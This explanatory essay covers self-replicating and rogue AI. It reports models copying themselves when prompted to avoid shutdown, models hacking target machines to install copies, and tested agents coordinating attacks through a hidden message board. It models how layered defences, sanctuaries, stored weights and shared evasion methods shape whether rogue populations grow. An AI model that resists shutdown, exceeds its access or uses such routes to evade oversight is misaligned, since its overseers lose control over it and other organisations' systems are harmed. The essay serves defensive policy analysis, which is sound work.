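Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and his colleagues tested 32 AI models. Of these, 11 copied themselves in response to prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In tests Pan's group published in 2025, one freely available model copied itself 70% of the time, but it already had access to the computer that would hold the copy.

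In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required models to break into a target computer before copying a model onto it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy could answer requests. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, excluding runs in which the model refused. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%. These models could not access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Two open-weight models that copied themselves succeeded in 19% and 33% of runs.

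The copies could also make further copies. Starting from a computer in Canada, one model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention.

The targets were easy, however, with a single weakness each and no further defences, and the researchers had supplied machines powerful enough to run the model. The results show that copying can work, but not how often it would work against defended computers. Roughly, a copy that succeeds in 19% of its attempts has to make more than five attempts before defenders shut it down, or R stays below 1. In a version of the test where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the same model succeeded in 6% of runs, which would require about 17 attempts.

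A self-replicating AI might not need a data centre. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests by the AI company Anthropic on cheap household devices. In one test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that the devices had an access point with no password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. It also quotes their conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

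Models small enough to run on such devices can already complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. A population of these replicators would grow slowly, taking days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months.

### Has evolution begun?

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AI systems have already hacked outside computers and broken out of their test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. His main example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board inside its systems, shared the weaknesses they had found and coordinated attacks on other organisations. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities,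 wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that researchers later traced the agents to at least 12 more websites.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, finds no sign in the official reports that these agents made full copies of themselves, but their ideas did spread. About ten hours after one agent set up the board, another agent with the same task found it and adopted the first agent's discoveries, along with its mistaken belief about how the task was scored. The second agent then began organising hundreds of others.

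Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, explains that to establish Darwinian evolution, researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Neither self-copying nor the spread of ideas is enough. Nobody has shown this among AI systems in the wild, and Cadotte considers it uncertain when such a case will occur.

Selection can change AI agents in a simulation, though. Chassang simulated 100 AI farmers that traded hops and barley to make beer. Each followed a short list of written principles, which it could revise between rounds. Farmers could not use the beer they sent to humans to expand their farms, so selection favoured selfish farmers. A principle of simple generosity soon disappeared. Refusing to trade with selfish partners preserved generosity for longer, and relaxing that refusal when selfish farmers became common worked better still,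 but generosity declined in every version. Chassang wrote the rules of reproduction himself, so the experiment shows what selection could do to such agents, but not that it is happening outside the simulation.

### The dispute over imperfect control

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI", meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to *Evolvable AI*, The Living Library's summary of their paper, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

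They argue that incomplete control undermines itself, because the copies that evade the control are the ones that reproduce. It therefore selects for evasion, as antibiotics select for resistance. They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because it could pass on what it had learned and design its own improvements. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, their main recommendation is that humans keep absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

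The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's AI is domesticated, because developers and customers choose which models survive and mostly choose obedient ones. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify themselves and leave descendants, people set the tests that determine which agents reproduce. He also notes that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. In July 2026 he published a shorter version of this argument in the journal that had carried the original paper.

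Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can fail too, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They accept that the recent cases of self-copying are "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say self-copying makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They want regulation before the danger is certain, because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society.

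In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution does not account for the benefits people lose by giving up a technology. He also argues that current models do not deceive people for their own ends, because their survival does not depend on whether the deception works.

The two sides are closer on escaped replicators. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that someone will eventually release one anyway and agrees that it would be very hard to eradicate. He predicts a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because people wrote those viruses and had to redesign them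 whenever defences improved.

Müller and colleagues are right that imperfect control favours copies that can evade it. But those copies can become more common among the survivors even while the population shrinks. No single HIV drug is perfect, yet three together prevent resistance in most patients. Combining several imperfect controls could similarly prevent self-replicating AI from evolving resistance.

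### An example with imperfect layers

Suppose that each rogue copy attempts to make 20 more before defenders shut it down, and that each layer of defence independently blocks 70% of attempts. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. With n layers,

R = 20 × 0.3ⁿ.

| Layers | R with all layers working | R after a copy defeats one | R after a copy defeats two |
|---|---|---|---|
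| 2 | 1.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Three layers are enough to make the population shrink, but a copy that defeats any one of them can start a growing population. Four layers meet the redundancy condition without any layer having to be close to perfect, because a copy that defeats one still has an R of 0.54.

The fourth layer matters more than the fall in R suggests. Suppose 1,000 copies escape and one new copy in 1,000 has a random change that defeats any given layer. Against three layers, the escaped copies make about 1,170 more before dying out, and on average three or four of these defeat a layer. Each of those has about a 75% chance of founding a growing population. Against four layers, the escaped copies make only about 190 more, and a copy must defeat two layers to found a growing population. The expected number that defeat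 two is about 0.004, roughly 900 times lower than the three or four that defeat one layer in the three-layer case.

The example also shows how evasion can spread in a population that is dying out. Suppose four layers act on 1,000 ordinary copies and 10 copies that can defeat one of the layers. After five generations, the evasive copies have risen from 1% to about 80% of the expected population, which has fallen to less than one copy.

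The calculation assumes that each layer stops attempts independently of the others. If the 30% of attempts that get through a layer all target organisations that neglect every kind of security, four layers block no more than one, and R is 6. A single flaw that disables two layers would raise R from 0.16 to 1.8, just as cross-resistance weakens a pair of drugs.

Each attempt may also take far fewer resources for software than for a microbe. If each copy made 200 attempts instead of 20, R with four layers would be 1.6, and defenders would need six layers to restore the original margin.

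### Where the layers could be

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) designed its RepliBench tests around what a self-copying system needs to do, such as obtain computers and money and keep its copies running. Defenders have a chance to intervene at each of these tasks. The table lists one possible layer of defence for each task and a way around it.

| What a copy needs | Possible layer | Way around it |
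|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security at the AI developer | Use an open-weight model |
| Computers | Identity checks by computing providers | Break into other people's computers |
| Money | Checks on payments | Use cryptocurrency, or steal computing time |
| A way into new machines | Network defence, including prompt repairs | Find machines that nobody maintains |
| Time to make copies | Detection and takedown | Move elsewhere, or leave stored copies |

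Some of these layers have already stopped AI systems in tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models could complete many of the separate steps but had particular trouble with identity checks. Unlike the other layers, takedown removes copies that have already succeeded. If it shortened their running time enough to reduce each copy's attempts from 20 to 6, it would lower R as much as a layer that blocked 70% of attempts.

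However, a system can avoid three of the five layers by running an open-weight model on a hacked computer, because it then needs no stolen weights, no account with a provider and no money. Only network defence and takedown remain, and with two layers R is 1.8. The models in the tests by Air and colleagues took this route. HIV treatment has the same weakness in tissues that only some of the drugs reach. Defenders would therefore gain most by adding layers to the easiest route, for example by restricting what a hacked machine can connect to and by watching for large, unexplained data transfers.

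*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes controls for developers to apply before release. AI agents would need human approval to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and developers would record which variant descended from which. These measures could prevent an escape and help investigators trace one. But a rogue copy could discard its signature, so signatures would stop it only on computers that refuse to run unsigned systems.

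### Gaps in coverage

Even a small gap in coverage can cancel the benefit of four layers. If 5% of attempts reach computers that no layer protects, then

R = 20 × (0.95 × 0.3⁴ + 0.05) = 1.15.

In this example, if copies choose their targets at random, the population can grow once the unprotected share exceeds about 4%. Unlike a virus in the body, which cannot look for a sanctuary, an AI system could search for unprotected computers and direct most of its attempts there.

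A sanctuary matters even if it can hold only a limited number of copies. Cadotte shows that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even when each leaves fewer than one successor, provided that an expanding population elsewhere keeps producing more. In the four-layer example, if 1,000 new copies arrived from unprotected computers each week and a generation took a week, the protected computers would always contain about 1,190 copies. Doubling the supply would double that number. Hospital wards face a similar problem when patients keep arriving with bacteria that already resist both drugs.

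Closing the gaps would take cooperation between companies and between countries. A computing provider that checks its customers carefully pays for the checks and may lose business, while much of the benefit goes to others. Farmers have the same incentive to let their neighbours plant the refuges. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once a self-copying population is loose, no single party has the authority to shut it down everywhere. Household devices would be especially hard to cover because they have millions of owners.

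*The Closing Window* (2026) raises a related problem with dangerous models that people run deliberately. Such a model could probably run on a computing cluster that nobody monitors. If only a few people had its weights, the authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that no other copies existed.

### Stored copies

A stored file of model weights could act like HIV's latent reservoir or a bank of weed seeds. The file is inactive, so monitoring for suspicious activity would not detect it. If defenders shut down every running copy and then relaxed their controls, one stored copy could restart the population.

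Unlike a resting T cell, a file needs a person or another program to start it, so defenders could look for programs set to run later and for large files with no known purpose. An old copy would also lack anything later copies had learned, unless someone had stored that knowledge with it.

Open-weight models are a much larger reserve, and anyone can download them. In a few of the tests by Air and colleagues, the AI system downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested it. Even if defenders destroyed every rogue copy of such a model, the public weights could be used to make more. The layered defences would have to stay in place for as long as computers remained vulnerable, much as people with HIV have to keep taking their drugs.

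### Shared know-how and redesign

In the four-layer example, a copy that defeats one layer passes the ability only to its own descendants. But any of the Hugging Face agents that could read the message board could use what another had discovered. Chassang compares such exchanges to the spread of plasmids.

Sharing removes much of the benefit of the fourth layer. Suppose one copy among 1,000 defeats a layer and posts the method. All the surviving copies then face only three working layers, and their R rises from 0.16 to 0.54. The population still shrinks, but the next shared discovery would let it grow. Defenders could find and remove the places where agents exchange information. They could also repair the defeated layer more easily than doctors can restore a drug to full strength, and the repair would make the shared method useless to every copy at once.

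Redesign departs further from biology, because changes need not be random. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them. The figure of one useful change per 1,000 copies would then no longer apply. A copy might study a layer until it found a way through, as the attackers in Lohn's model of layered security do, and then start on the next.

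Redundancy alone can't stop an opponent that learns in this way, so defenders would also need to detect it quickly. Detection would be harder if a copy planned on an unprotected computer, where defenders could not remove it after a failed attempt.

### Growth that depends on numbers

The example also treats R as fixed, but AI systems might become better at spreading as their numbers increase. In the model by Crawley and Tanaka, N cooperating systems make a joint attempt to add more, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new systems per existing member, and a share μ of the population is lost in the same period. The population grows if

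κ·p(N) > μ.

Suppose that a success adds one new system for every two members (κ = 0.5) and that a tenth of the population is lost each period (μ = 0.1). The population then grows only if the joint attempt succeeds more than 20% of the time. If ten systems succeed 5% of the time, their numbers fall by 7.5% a period. If 1,000 systems succeed 40% of the time, their numbers rise by 10% a period, although no individual system is more capable. Ecologists use the term "strong Allee effect" when a population shrinks below a threshold size and can grow above it.

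Cooperation could weaken every layer without defeating any of them. If it reduced the share of attempts that each layer blocks from 70% to 50%, R with four layers would rise from 0.16 to 1.25. Tests on a few agents would not reveal this effect, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing gradually larger groups in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models. They offer their model as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. It assumes that the share of systems lost stays constant, although a larger population might be easier to detect.

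Different lineages could also help one another. Cadotte gives an example of two lineages that each die out alone but grow when they interact. This might happen if one were good at finding passwords and the other at installing copies. Anyone who tested each lineage separately would then underestimate the danger.

Cadotte's analysis also shows that two controls can each work alone and still fail in rotation. In a hypothetical population with two types of copies, X and Y, each X makes two Ys and each Y makes nothing under the first control, while each Y makes two Xs and each X makes nothing under the second. Either control alone wipes out the population within two generations. But if defenders alternate between them, starting with the first control and a population of Xs, the population doubles every generation, though real defences may never interact so neatly.

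### Lessons from antibiotics

Chassang draws three practical lessons from antibiotic resistance. The first is to avoid exposing AI agents to weak safeguards, because they could learn from these how to get past stronger ones, just as low doses of an antibiotic can favour resistant bacteria. He argues that laboratories that test agents under poor security put everyone else at risk, because what the agents learn can spread through files and code. Once developers detect serious misbehaviour, they should contain the agent and make everything it wrote inaccessible to other agents.

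The history of drug combinations suggests introducing the layers together, a step Chassang does not discuss. In the example, a single layer leaves R at 6, so the population keeps growing while copies that defeat the layer, with an R of 20, take over. If defenders add a second layer only then, it acts alone against most of the population. Tuberculosis doctors made the same mistake when they added one drug at a time to a failing treatment. Four layers would do the most good if they were all working before any population escaped.

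The second lesson is to keep some defences in reserve, as doctors do with certain antibiotics. Chassang suggests keeping the AI models used for monitoring more capable than those in wide use, so that rogue agents have had no chance to adapt to them. But if defenders have four layers and hold one back, the remaining three no longer meet the redundancy condition, so the defenders would need a fifth. They would also have to test the reserve in private, because an untested defence may not work.

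The third lesson is to regulate stress tests. Researchers who breed resistant bacteria to learn how resistance evolves work under biosafety rules. Chassang proposes similar oversight for experiments that train AI systems to get around safeguards, with stricter requirements for more dangerous capabilities.

He also recognises that bacteria are an incomplete model, because AI agents can reason about the future. He therefore draws on research on insurgencies, in which small groups hide among a larger population and governments depend on information from the people around them. He suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognise and report misbehaviour by others. These agents could watch places that no central monitor can. This layer would be less independent than it looked if the reporting agents and the rogue ones came from the same model.

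### Why refuges have no clear counterpart

Refuges protect Bt crops because resistant insects mate with susceptible ones and have offspring that the crop can kill. A self-copying AI system doesn't need a mate, and its copies can inherit everything that helped it survive. Developers can merge two models into one, but a rogue system that did so would have good reason to keep the useful traits of both.

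A refuge can also slow resistance in asexual populations by preserving susceptible competitors, which is the idea behind adaptive therapy for cancer. The equivalent for rogue AI would be to tolerate some easily controlled copies so that they occupied computers that copies harder to control would otherwise use. This could work only if computers were scarce and the easily controlled copies held on to them. Every tolerated copy could also cause harm, look for weaknesses and share what it found. Repairing a vulnerable computer keeps all rogue copies off it without these risks.
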